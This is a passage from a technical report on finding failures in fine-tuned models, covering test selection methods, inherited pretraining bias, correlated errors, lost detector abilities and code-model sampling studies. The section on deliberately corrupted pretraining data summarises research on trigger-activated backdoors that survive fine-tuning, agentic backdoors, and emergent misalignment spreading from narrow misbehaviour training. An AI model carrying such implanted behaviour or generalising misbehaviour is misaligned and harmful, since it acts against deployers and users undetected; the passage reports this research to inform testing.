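### Why the hospital might gain less

The way the test pools were built probably favours MetaSel. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues made each pool by corrupting images from the source test set, and MetaSel's training data includes labelled clean images from the same set. Unless they removed the matching images, MetaSel had already been trained on whether the fine-tuned model was right about the clean version of many images in the pool. It doesn't use the pixels, but an image that a network misclassifies when clean is likely to produce similar logits,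 and a similar error, when slightly blurred. MetaSel would not have this advantage on the hospital's new scans, which are not altered copies of images from any test set.

The choice of models is also favourable. The experiments cover 68 of the 84 combinations of four tasks, seven corruptions and three levels of severity. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left out combinations in which the corruption was too damaging for fine-tuning to produce an accurate model. The three levels also exclude the mildest, where fine-tuning would have changed little, and the most severe, where even people struggle to recognise the images. The results therefore apply when fine-tuning has clearly worked, and a hospital may not know whether it has until it tests the model.

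In each test, the pool had the same corruption as the fine-tuning data. This is like a hospital whose new scans come from the same machines as its fine-tuning scans. If the hospital later adds a portable machine, MetaSel will have no examples of failures on that machine's scans and can only apply what it learned from the fixed machines. The published method also addresses only covariate shift, so it does not cover a hospital that defines pneumonia more narrowly than the developer of the pretrained model did.

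The biggest restriction is that both models must have the same classes, so the hospital can't compare its model directly with a network pretrained on web photographs. It could instead make a rough "before" model by freezing the pretrained network and training only a new last layer on its three diagnoses, then compare this with the fully fine-tuned model. That would provide all six of MetaSel's inputs. But Abbasishahkoo and colleagues' results come from networks that had already learned the task, so they don't show how well this comparison would work.

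For text or audio, the tester would also have to replace ODIN, because it changes pixels. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues expect the rest of the method to work on other types of input, but all 68 of their models classify images.

### Disagreement among retrained copies

A tester without the pretrained model can create other versions by training again. Meta-model, the most frequent runner-up to MetaSel, trains several networks with the same design as the model under test but different random starting weights, then counts how many give a different label. It belongs to a line of work on choosing tests by uncertainty. *Enhancing DNN Test Data Selection Through Uncertainty-Based and Data Distribution-Aware Approaches* (Demir, 2024) developed that work into a framework for finding failures and their causes.

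Meta-model combines the count with an ordinary uncertainty score such as DeepGini by logistic regression:

probability of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × uncertainty + *c* × number of copies that disagree))

The tester fits *a*, *b* and *c* to labelled examples of the model's right and wrong answers. With *a* = −4, *b* = 5 and *c* = 0.8, a scan with a DeepGini of 0.02 and no disagreement has an estimated failure probability of 2%. If four of five copies disagree, this rises to 33%. A scan with a DeepGini of 0.5 on which all the copies agree has an estimated failure probability of 18%. The radiologist would therefore read the confident but disputed diagnosis before the uncertain one, whereas any score based only on the model's own probabilities would put the uncertain one first.

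The original experiments used popular image datasets and networks, with and without out-of-distribution inputs. The evidence on fine-tuned models comes from a comparison by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, in which Meta-model came second in 20 of 28 cases on clothing but only six of 28 on digits. On the largest network, training the five copies took about 130 minutes, and ranking the pool took a little over six minutes.

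It isn't obvious what a retrained copy of a fine-tuned model should be. If the hospital trained five networks from random weights on its 5,000 scans, they would probably be much weaker than the model under test, and many disagreements would come from the copies' mistakes. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues chose the size of their fine-tuning sets so that a fine-tuned model would outperform one trained from scratch on the same images. Training copies as good as the original would require the pretraining data.

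The practical alternative is to start every copy from the same pretrained weights and vary only the fine-tuning. These copies should be about as accurate as the model under test, though they share the pretrained model's flaws. A hospital that did its own fine-tuning can afford this, since fine-tuning on 5,000 scans is cheap. A customer of a fine-tuning service would have to pay for each extra run, and someone who downloaded a stranger's model usually lacks the data to repeat the fine-tuning.

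### Disagreement among checkpoints

NCIP (neural-collapse-inspired prioritization), which Liu and colleagues propose in their 2026 comparison, uses the many versions of a network that training produces and most developers delete. The idea is that a network's answers to easy inputs stop changing early in training, whereas its answers to inputs near a decision boundary keep changing as the boundary shifts.

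NCIP measures how far each checkpoint's probabilities are from the final model's:

instability(*x*) = average over checkpoints of ½ Σ |checkpoint's probability − final probability|, summed over the classes

Suppose the final chest classifier gives two scans the same probabilities, 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the hospital also uses two earlier checkpoints.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Final model | Instability |
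|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan C | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.217 |
| Scan D | 0.88, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.010 |

For scan C, the three distances are 0.60, 0.05 and 0, which average 0.217. Every score based on the final probabilities is the same for both scans, but NCIP ranks scan C far above scan D because the model previously gave a higher probability to a different diagnosis for scan C.

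The full score adds the final model's margin:

NCIP(*x*) = z(instability) + z(1 − margin)

Here z means subtracting the pool's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so both parts have equal weight. The method needs only the checkpoints, not labels or training data.

Liu and colleagues choose 30 checkpoints using neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. Once a classifier labels almost all its training data correctly, further training pulls the activations for each class towards a single point and spreads these points out at equal angles. The last layer's class weights follow the same pattern, so NCIP calculates the cosine of the angle between each pair of classes' weights and takes the standard deviation of these cosines, which falls as the angles become more equal. It excludes checkpoints from the first tenth of training, starts with the final checkpoint, and repeatedly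 adds the one whose standard deviation is furthest from those of the checkpoints already chosen.

A perfect ordering scores 1. Across the comparison's 14 combinations of dataset and network, NCIP averaged 0.909 over the full lists and 0.70 over the first 500 inputs, while maximum probability averaged 0.88 and 0.65. Liu and colleagues report relative gains of 1.5% to 16.6% over competing methods for the full lists and 4.9% to 20.6% for the first 500 inputs.

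These averages combine results that differ widely between tasks. About half of NCIP's lead over maximum probability on the full lists comes from two small transformer text classifiers. On the other 12 networks, the lead averages 1.4 points. On one image network, NCIP was slightly behind DeepGini over the first 500 inputs. On deliberately attacked images, NCIP did better than the simple scores over the full lists (0.937 to 0.895) but no better over the first 500 inputs.

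In an ablation study, instability, or disagreement between checkpoints, averaged 0.885 on its own. This was almost the same as the 0.882 average for the final model's margin, which needs no checkpoints. Adding the margin to instability raised the average to 0.888, while adding the special choice of checkpoints raised it to 0.903. So the choice of which versions to compare seems to matter more than the comparison itself.

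Instability alone was also poor at finding different kinds of failure. Liu and colleagues count each pair of true class and wrong answer as one kind. With a budget of 5% of the pool on a network with 100 classes, instability found 260 kinds, DeepGini found 360 and the full NCIP score found 374.

The theory about neural collapse cannot explain all of these gains. Film reviews have only two classes, so there is only one angle to measure, and its standard deviation is zero at every checkpoint. It therefore can't be used to choose between checkpoints. Yet the choice of checkpoints raised the score of one film-review classifier from 0.715 to 0.851, the largest improvement in the ablation study. Perhaps the procedure happened to include more checkpoints from a useful stage of training. The hospital's benign-or-malignant nodule classifier also has two classes, so the hospital would do just as well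 by spreading its choices evenly over the training run.

### Checkpoints from fine-tuning

Most of the evidence for NCIP comes from long training runs. The 14 classifiers made between 100 and 500 passes through their training data, whereas fine-tuning often makes only a few and may end before neural collapse sets in. Liu and colleagues also tested NCIP with checkpoints from early in training. On one network that sorts photographs into ten classes, it scored 0.81 with 10 checkpoints and 0.94 with 100. DeepGini scored 0.94 on the fully trained version of the same network without using any checkpoints.

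Their one test with fine-tuning checkpoints used two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125m, which they fine-tuned on encyclopedia text. They counted an output as a failure if its words overlapped too little with a reference text. NCIP scored 0.706 on OPT-125m, the highest of the methods tested, and 0.587 on GPT-2, just below the best score of 0.596. These results modestly support the idea that fine-tuning checkpoints can be useful, but they are weak evidence for a classifier like the hospital's, because a text can differ from the reference and still be good.

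The hospital can save checkpoints several times during each pass through its 5,000 scans. Thirty copies of a network with 300 million weights would take about 36 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary disk. For a language model with 7 billion weights, 30 copies would take 420 gigabytes even at two bytes per weight. The hospital has to decide to save them before fine-tuning starts, because the only way to get them afterwards is to repeat the run. Liu and colleagues say that NCIP is not meant for third-party models whose checkpoints are unavailable, so most people who download a fine-tuned model can't use it.

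If the pretrained model performs the same task, it can serve as the earliest checkpoint. MetaSel compares only the models from before and after fine-tuning, while NCIP follows the answers of the checkpoints in between. A hospital with the pretrained model and these checkpoints could check whether a scan's diagnosis changed once and then stayed the same, which suggests a correction, or kept switching.

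### Versions made by disturbing the network

Someone who has only the fine-tuned model's weights can still make other versions by altering the model. Monte Carlo dropout is one way to do this. EffiMAP, another method in Liu and colleagues' comparison, makes small changes to both the network and the input and prioritizes the inputs whose answers change most.

Neither dropout nor EffiMAP was a good substitute for real versions of the model. Dropout averaged 0.71 over the full lists, compared with 0.88 for DeepGini, and did worse than random order on both networks with 100 classes of photographs. EffiMAP averaged 0.86 on the ten image networks, compared with 0.92 for DeepGini, and took more than an hour to prepare for the largest ones. A tester who has only the weights would do better with a simple confidence score such as DeepGini.

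Artificial changes to the network may work poorly because they measure how sensitive it is to damage, and a network can be sensitive on inputs that it gets right. Checkpoints and retrained copies come from training, so their disagreements are more likely to involve answers that the data did not determine.

### Estimating the failure rate from agreement

The hospital can also use extra copies of the model to estimate the model's failure rate. One method, agreement-on-the-line, relies on a pattern that researchers have observed in many neural networks. Unlike the theorem that equates disagreement with error, it does not assume a calibrated ensemble.

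*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on an earlier finding that if researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line. The paper found that when they do, the rates at which pairs of models agree lie close to the same line. When accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement usually doesn't either. A tester can measure agreement without labels and use it to find the line and predict accuracy.

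The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces each percentage with the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a cumulative normal curve reaches that percentage. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes several copies and compares them on held-back scans and on the new pool. One pair agrees on 85% of the held-back scans and 73.5% of the pool. Another pair agrees on 95% and 86.8%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2. The model under test is right on 90% of the held-back scans, which is 1.28 on the probit scale. The line then gives 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.2, or about 0.82, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80% on the pool. The hospital would therefore expect about 2,000 failures among its 10,000 scans. In practice, it would need more than two pairs,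 with a good range of agreement rates, to check whether the points form a line.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether the agreement-on-the-line pattern appears in fine-tuned models. Copies lightly fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights might be too alike for the method to work. The paper compared three ways of making them differ: giving the new last layer different random starting weights, showing the training examples in a different order, and training on different subsets of the data. Only the random last layer reliably produced the pattern across image and language tasks. Models fine-tuned on the same task from different pretrained networks could also produce it.

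This method suits a hospital that starts from a general image network, because it has to add a new last layer anyway and can start that layer with different random weights in each copy. A hospital that starts from another hospital's pneumonia classifier would normally keep the existing last layer, so its copies would differ only in the order or choice of training scans. It would have to replace that layer to get the variation the method needs.

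The estimate gives the hospital a failure rate but doesn't identify which scans to check. It is also an extrapolation from other tasks. If the copies made the same errors on blurred scans, their agreement would make the estimated failure rate too low.

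## Experiments that vary the pretraining data

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share the flaws in those weights, and a deployer can't tell how many failures those flaws cause. Researchers can find out by pretraining one network on flawed data and another on clean data, fine-tuning both in the same way, and comparing the results.

### Why fine-tuning can leave an error in place

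Suppose a simple pneumonia classifier uses two features of a scan: a shadow on the lung (+1 if present, −1 if not) and the letter P, which technicians print on scans from portable machines (1 if present, 0 if not). The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs "pneumonia" if the total is positive. In the pretraining data, most portable scans came from very ill patients, so the pretrained weights are 2 for the shadow and 6 for the letter.

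The hospital fine-tunes this classifier on 5,000 scans from fixed machines, none of which has the letter. For each scan, training changes a weight in proportion to (predicted probability − true label) × (value of the feature). The letter's value is always 0, so its weight stays at 6 however long the training lasts. Say the weight for the shadow rises to 2.5. A healthy patient then has a portable scan with no shadow:

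| Model | Total | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | −2 + 6 = 4 | Pneumonia | 98% |
| Fine-tuned | −2.5 + 6 = 3.5 | Pneumonia | 97% |

Both models give the same wrong answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Comparing checkpoints from the fine-tuning run doesn't reveal it either, because they all have the same weight of 6, as does every copy that the hospital fine-tunes from the same starting weights with a different seed. Confidence scores don't help because the wrong answer has a high score. MetaSel predicts errors where fine-tuning moved the decision boundary, and here the boundary hardly moved.

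Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general version for logistic regression, the type of model in this example. If the fine-tuning inputs don't vary in every direction, and the training loss has a minimum, then with a suitable learning rate:

final weights = part set by the fine-tuning data + part of the initial weights perpendicular to that data

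The second part causes inherited errors, but it also provides much of the value of pretraining. If the pretraining data had led the classifier to give the letter a weight of 0, fine-tuning would have left that weight unchanged too, and the classifier would handle portable scans correctly even though the hospital's own data contains none.

### Biases planted in the pretraining data

Real networks have many layers, and fine-tuning can change the features themselves, so the proof does not cover them. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested such networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection that developers often use for pretraining. They pretrained one network on the altered collection and a control network on the original, then fine-tuned both on other image tasks that contained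 no yellow squares.

They measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified picture made the network misclassify it. This happened more often with the network pretrained on the altered pictures, across a range of fine-tuning tasks. The effect was weaker when all the layers were fine-tuned than when only a new last layer was trained. When all the layers were fine-tuned, most of the other network designs they tried seemed more resistant than their main one. The number of altered pictures made no clear difference after fine-tuning, so a tester can't assume that a rare flaw in the pretraining data is harmless.

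Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more realistic bias. They pretrained a network to sort faces into young and old, using 4,000 young women and 4,000 old men but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They pretrained a control network on 2,500 of each group. They then fine-tuned on women only, half of them young and half old. The network pretrained on the skewed data was still more likely to call a man old, whichever layers they fine-tuned. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, adding equal numbers of young and old men to the fine-tuning set did not remove the bias.

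In their last experiment, Salman and colleagues tested an association they had not planted. An ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet associates yellow circles with tennis balls. They fine-tuned it on ten classes of small photographs, none of which was tennis balls, and then laid a yellow circle over the test pictures. The network's predictions shifted towards particular classes, but the predictions of a network trained from scratch on the same ten classes did not. This is the closest of their tests to a deployer's position, but it measures sensitivity to an artificial overlay, not how many failures an ordinary test pool contains.

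Other work suggests that such biases are often easy to correct. When Salman and colleagues added the yellow square to random fine-tuning pictures, full fine-tuning removed the bias, though training only the last layer did not. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found, in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, that fine-tuned models inherit biases but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with negligible loss of performance. The pretrained model also matters. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) reports that one released network with strong gender associations kept them after fine-tuning, while a smaller network mostly took on the new dataset's associations.

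However, someone has to know about a bias to correct it. The hospital could add portable scans of healthy patients to its fine-tuning data if it suspected that the model relied on the letter P, but the evidence for that suspicion is in the pretraining data.

### Which shifts pretraining helps with

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested what their theorem implies for real networks. The theorem suggests that pretraining can help only on inputs that could not plausibly have come from the fine-tuning data, such as night photographs for a model fine-tuned on daytime ones. Pretraining should not help if the fine-tuning data contains every kind of input but in misleading proportions, for example if 90% of its cats are indoors and 90% of its dogs are outdoors.

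They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy predicted from its performance on familiar data. They based the prediction on 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, and compared these with 55 models that other developers had pretrained on different data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. On sketches of the objects in ImageNet, some pretrained models did much better than predicted. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles the original, the largest gain over the prediction was 1.80 percentage points, even though the largest model had learned from 2 billion captioned images.

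Sketches and photographs differ in many ways, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also built four simpler shifts. In two, the shifted data contained nothing new. One changed how common each class was, and the other added a colour tint that matched the class in the fine-tuning data but not in the test data. Pretrained models had almost no advantage on these. The other two shifts turned the test pictures upside down or gave them tints absent from the fine-tuning data, and pretrained models had a large advantage on both.

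This limits how much the missing pretraining data matters to the hospital. If most of its pneumonia patients were lying down and most of its healthy patients were standing, the model may have learned to detect posture instead of disease. A better pretrained model would probably not have prevented this, and the hospital can find the problem by studying its own 5,000 scans. The pretraining data matters more for scans unlike those 5,000.

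The hospital could roughly separate these two groups of scans by training a classifier on its fine-tuning scans and its test pool. Cohen-Wang and colleagues split real test sets this way, using a classifier like those used to estimate density ratios. The split would show where the model depends on what it learned in pretraining, but not whether that was the right thing to learn. The rule also has exceptions, such as ImageNet-V2, where pretraining gave little benefit even on the images that looked least like the originals, perhaps because those images are harder.

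### Inherited errors in language models

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that most research on inherited bias concerns language models. Pretraining a large language model several times is very expensive, so Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the fine-tuning data instead. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question shifts the answer towards that number.

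The models' bias patterns depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 on a scale from −1 to 1 for how well models fit their assigned groups, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. Even a score of 0.104 means the groups are loose. The two pretrained models also differ in design, so pretraining data alone may not explain the difference. But Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned.

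Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed OLMo-3-7B through its released training stages. They asked it to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and asked each question 30 times directly and in 30 everyday scenarios. After fine-tuning, the model named the monarch every time when asked directly and in 93% of the scenarios. Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if it survives this rewording and shallow if it does not. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of questions with a shallow preference from 8.0% to 25.0%, but the share with a deep one only from 9.8% to 10.8%.

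They then checked whether the pretrained model had the same favourite answer. It did for 20.7% of the shallowest preferences and 62.3% of the deepest. A preference for monarchs is not an error, but two checks would miss an error that behaved like this, because rewording the question would not change the answer and the pretrained model would give the same answer in most cases.

### How many failures a comparison misses

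If two models have failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of inputs on which both are wrong is:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues use this formula to study pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. In the earlier example, the pretrained classifier was wrong on 10% of the hospital's 10,000 scans and the fine-tuned one on 4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 40 scans, and a comparison could reveal at least 360 of the fine-tuned model's 400 failures. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the correlation between models of the same family averaged 0.36. At that correlation, both classifiers would be wrong on about 250 scans, as they were in the example. A comparison would reveal one of these shared failures only if the two wrong diagnoses differed.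 If the fine-tuned model had inherited all its errors unchanged, a comparison would reveal none of them.

Using a model from a different family lowered the average correlation to 0.26 in the same test, but the share of false claims that both models accepted changed little. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The second model's accuracy also matters, because a more independent model that makes more errors may be no better as a check.

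Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Among 71 language models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, did so 97% of the time. Models that shared a developer or a base design made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even unrelated ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

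*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes disagreement as strong evidence that an output should be checked, but agreement as only weak evidence that the output is correct.

Distance from the fine-tuning data is a more promising signal for inherited errors, because the theorem suggests that these errors persist mainly where that data is missing. In the earlier example, no fine-tuning scan has the letter P, so a portable scan should produce unusual activations and get a high surprise score. The hospital can also remove the letter from a scan and check whether the diagnosis changes, much as Salman and colleagues added yellow circles. This test needs no labels, but someone must first think of testing the letter.

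### Abilities lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also damage something the pretrained model did well. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, studied this in object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and name them. They fine-tuned four released detectors on small specialised datasets, including one of tabletop objects and one of car parts and damage. Each had 247 images, 185 of them for training. They then measured coverage, the share of objects outside the new task's categories on which the detector still put a box. An object counted as covered if at least one of the detector's top 300 boxes overlapped its true box closely enough. Under the looser of two thresholds, the overlap had to be at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes.

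The tests for the new task did not reveal the damage. One detector, OWLv2, improved from 63.8 to 79.8 on the tabletop task's standard accuracy measure, while its coverage of other objects fell from 98.0% to 78.0%. At the stricter threshold of 70% overlap, coverage fell from 90.1% to 37.8%. Two versions of another detector, YOLOX, had identical accuracy on the car task but differed by 11.4 points in coverage at that threshold.

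Bui and colleagues then divided 752 categories outside the new tasks by whether the pretrained detector had learned to detect them. They did this for three detectors and two fine-tuning tasks, with five seeds each.

| Categories | Number | Change in coverage after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The detector learned them in pretraining | 61 | Fell by 2.75 to 9.31 points |
| The detector never learned them | 691 | Rose by 2.51 to 4.51 points |

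The split depends on knowing what the pretraining data covered. Bui and colleagues knew because the developers had trained these three detectors on COCO, a public collection with 80 labelled categories. A deployer whose model was pretrained on undisclosed data could not make the same split.

The pretrained model's performance can substitute for the pretraining data. Suppose fine-tuning makes a detector lose 10% of the objects it used to cover and gain 20% of those it used to miss. A category that starts at 95% coverage then falls to 86.5%, while one that starts at 50% rises to 55%. Bui and colleagues fitted a loss rate and a gain rate, then used them to predict each group's change from its starting coverage alone. The predictions had the right direction in all six combinations of detector and task, but the method failed when they grouped objects by size.

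A tester can therefore take public labelled images of categories that might matter in deployment and run the pretrained model on them. Where it does well, the tester can run the fine-tuned model on the same images to see whether it has lost that ability. If the hospital started from another hospital's pneumonia classifier, it could run both models on a public set of labelled portable scans. A fall in accuracy from, say, 92% to 80% would be a good reason to spend much of the label budget on portable scans from the wards.

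Comparing the two models works much better here than for inherited errors, because the pretrained model is right and the fine-tuned one is wrong. On unlabelled pictures, a tester could look for objects that only the pretrained detector boxes. The fine-tuned detector's confidence helps little, since an object it has not boxed gets no score, but its discarded boxes may help. When Bui and colleagues counted all 8,400 of YOLOX's candidate boxes instead of the top 300, the loss at the looser threshold shrank from 10.5 to 0.8 points on the tabletop task and from 17.8 to 2.4 on the car task, so the detector was still finding most of these objects but ranking them too low.

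These experiments are closer to practice than those with planted biases, because they use released detectors and unaltered pretraining data. But they cover only one main checkpoint per design and use very small fine-tuning sets. A lost ability is a failure only if the deployment requires it. For example, losing the ability to detect dogs matters in a robot that may hit one, but not in a classifier used only on chest scans.

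### Deliberately corrupted pretraining data

Much pretraining data comes from the open web, where an attacker can publish text in the hope that developers will collect it. The attacker usually wants a model that behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) pretrained language models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on partly corrupted data, then fine-tuned them into chatbots with clean data. Three of the four behaviours they implanted were still measurable after fine-tuning.

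*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether the same can happen in agents, which are models that take actions instead of only writing text. The implanted behaviour would have to survive all the later training and then lead the deployed agent to act. The paper cites *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) as evidence that such behaviour survives fine-tuning. The 2025 paper is more cautious, saying in its discussion that it did not assess persistence through realistic safety training and that continued training on clean data may remove the behaviour in some settings.

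Selecting inputs from an ordinary test pool is a poor way to find this kind of fault. If one input in a million contained the trigger, a pool of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. Without a triggering input, the pool contains no such failure for a score to rank or a radiologist to find. Even with one, the pretrained model might well give the same wrong answer as the fine-tuned model, so comparing the two could miss the failure. A model from an unrelated supplier would be a better comparison, and a surprise score might flag the trigger if it looked unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. Neither method is guaranteed to work, because a supplier who controls the training can hide some faults from any efficient test.

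Zhang and colleagues show that implanted behaviour can survive fine-tuning, but they don't measure how many released models contain it. They chose the behaviours themselves, so they knew what to test for. A deployer worried about corruption would gain more from choosing a model with open pretraining data, or from limiting what the model can do without approval, than from labelling another 100 ordinary inputs.

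Pretraining data can also affect how far a fault from fine-tuning spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) varied the mix of synthetic pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models to misbehave in one narrow area. As the share of one type of example in the pretraining data rose from about a third to 100%, misbehaviour in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. Two deployers who made the same fine-tuning mistake could therefore get different amounts of misbehaviour in other areas, for reasons that neither could find in their own data.

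## Studies of published fine-tuned language models

Someone who downloads a model that another person fine-tuned has the finished network, a pool of unlabelled inputs and the capacity to label only a few of them. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tested methods for selecting which inputs to label in nearly this situation. They used 17 language models from Hugging Face that other people had fine-tuned to classify computer code, without training them further. With 200 labels per model, they measured how many failures each method found and how accurately it estimated the model's accuracy.

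| Task | What the model decides | Models | Inputs in the pool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | Whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing | 3 | 415,416 | 66% to 99% |
| Vulnerability detection | Whether a piece of C code has a security flaw | 5 | 2,732 | 46% to 69% |
| Technical debt | Whether Java code has maintenance problems that its developers admitted to, or which kinds | 9 | 1,255 | 42% to 75% |

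On average, the models were wrong on about 20% of the clone inputs and nearly 40% of the inputs for the other two tasks. Such high failure rates limit how much any selection method can improve on random choice. For vulnerability detection, a perfect choice of 200 inputs would find 2.6 times as many failures as a random choice, whereas for the hospital's 100 labels it would find 25 times as many. The pools also came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning data, so the study doesn't show how well the methods work after a change like a new scanner.

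Asgari and colleagues computed the four simple confidence scores and three surprise scores, LSA, DSA and MDSA. They describe the reference set for the surprise scores only as training data, but in their criteria for including a model, "training data" means the data used for fine-tuning. The surprise scores therefore required the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. Asgari and colleagues could get the fine-tuning data because all three datasets are public. A tester whose downloaded model was fine-tuned on private data could compute only the confidence scores.

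### Failures found with 200 labels

The study combined each score with 12 selection strategies and used simple random sampling as the thirteenth. It repeated every combination 30 times on each model. None of the strategies simply takes the 200 inputs with the highest scores. They all draw inputs partly by chance, which makes it possible to estimate the failure rate from the same labels. Four of them account for the most informative results:

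- DeepEST draws each new input either from those with high scores or, with a fixed probability, at random from the rest of the pool. It comes from *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), whose goal was to find failures and estimate accuracy with the same labels.
- RHC sampling, named after the statisticians Rao, Hartley and Cochran, divides the pool at random into as many groups as there are labels. It then draws one input from each group, with probability in proportion to the score.
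- MCUCB divides the pool into bands by score. As labels arrive, it sends more of the budget to bands that have produced many failures or whose failure rate is still uncertain.
- KCenterHT chooses bands that cover the whole range of scores, including the extremes, and samples at random within each band.

The table gives the typical number of failures among the 200 labelled inputs.

| Strategy and score | Clone detection | Technical debt | Vulnerability detection |
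|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 41 | 80 | 77 |
| DeepEST, confidence | 76 | 102 | 95 |
| DeepEST, margin | 77 | 102 | 95 |
| DeepEST, DSA | 88 | 119 | 75 |
| RHC, margin | 92 | 102 | 94 |
| RHC, DSA | 97 | 119 | 68 |
| MCUCB, DSA | 62 | 126 | 79 |
| KCenterHT, confidence | 42 | 80 | 76 |

The best combination found more than twice as many failures as random sampling on clone detection, 58% more on technical debt and 24% more on vulnerability detection. Across all tasks and budgets from 50 to 800 labels, margin and confidence had the best average ranks among the seven scores, and DeepEST and RHC had the best among the strategies.

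DSA was the best score on two of the three tasks. But on vulnerability detection, RHC with DSA found fewer failures than random sampling, and a tester with a new task could not have predicted this. Confidence and margin never beat random sampling by as much as DSA did on the other two tasks, but with DeepEST or RHC they beat it on every task. They also take almost no extra time to compute once the model has run. Across the 17 models, scoring 1,000 inputs typically took two and a half minutes, nearly all of it spent running the network.

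DSA's advantage on technical debt may arise because seven of the nine models can assign several kinds of debt to one piece of code, but the confidence score uses only the most probable kind. A model can assign that kind a high probability and still miss another.

### How the results compare with image classifiers

The study repeats and extends *DeepSample*, an earlier study on images. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) trained nine classifiers from scratch, three each on handwritten digits, photographs in ten classes and photographs in 100 classes. They also used 200 labels and 30 repetitions for their main results. Random sampling found an average of 15, 57 and 78 failures on the three datasets, and DeepEST with confidence found about 80, 109 and 136.

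The gains were largest on the digits, where the models were right more than 90% of the time. With models this accurate, random sampling wastes most of its labels on examples they get right. This is encouraging for the hospital, whose classifier is right on 96% of scans, though the digit models had no separate pretraining stage.

In both studies, the best score for finding failures was not the best for estimating accuracy. Guerriero and colleagues compared confidence, LSA and DSA in 270 combinations of model, strategy and budget. Confidence found the most failures in 243 combinations. For estimating accuracy, DSA had the lowest error in 112, LSA in 85 and confidence in 73. On the code models, surprise scores were again best for estimating accuracy, but the top scores were LSA and MDSA rather than DSA.

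Simple unequal probability sampling (SUPS), which draws every input from the whole pool in proportion to its score, did much worse on code than on images. Guerriero and colleagues found it the best compromise between the two goals, and with confidence as the score, it found 70, 107 and 144 failures on the three image datasets. On the code models, it found 44 failures on clone detection, 89 on technical debt and 83 on vulnerability detection, only slightly more than random sampling did.

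This difference may be due to the two studies implementing SUPS, RHC or both differently, rather than to the code. The two strategies should select similar inputs from a large pool, and on the image datasets their results using confidence differed by less than two failures. But on clone detection, with more than 400,000 inputs to draw from, RHC found 83 failures using confidence and SUPS found 44. A tester who wants to use either strategy should therefore try it first on labelled data, such as the hospital's held-back scans.

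### Why a sample chosen for failures overstates the failure rate

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 inputs, and a selection score marks 100 of them as risky. The tester selects each risky input with probability 0.5 and each of the other 900 with probability 0.05. The resulting sample contains 50 risky inputs, 20 of which are failures, and 45 others, 2 of which are failures.

The raw failure rate in the sample is 22 out of 95, or 23%. It is too high as an estimate for the pool because more than half of the sample is risky, compared with a tenth of the pool. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each failure by the probability of selecting it:

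estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ size of pool) × sum over the failures found of (1 ÷ selection probability)

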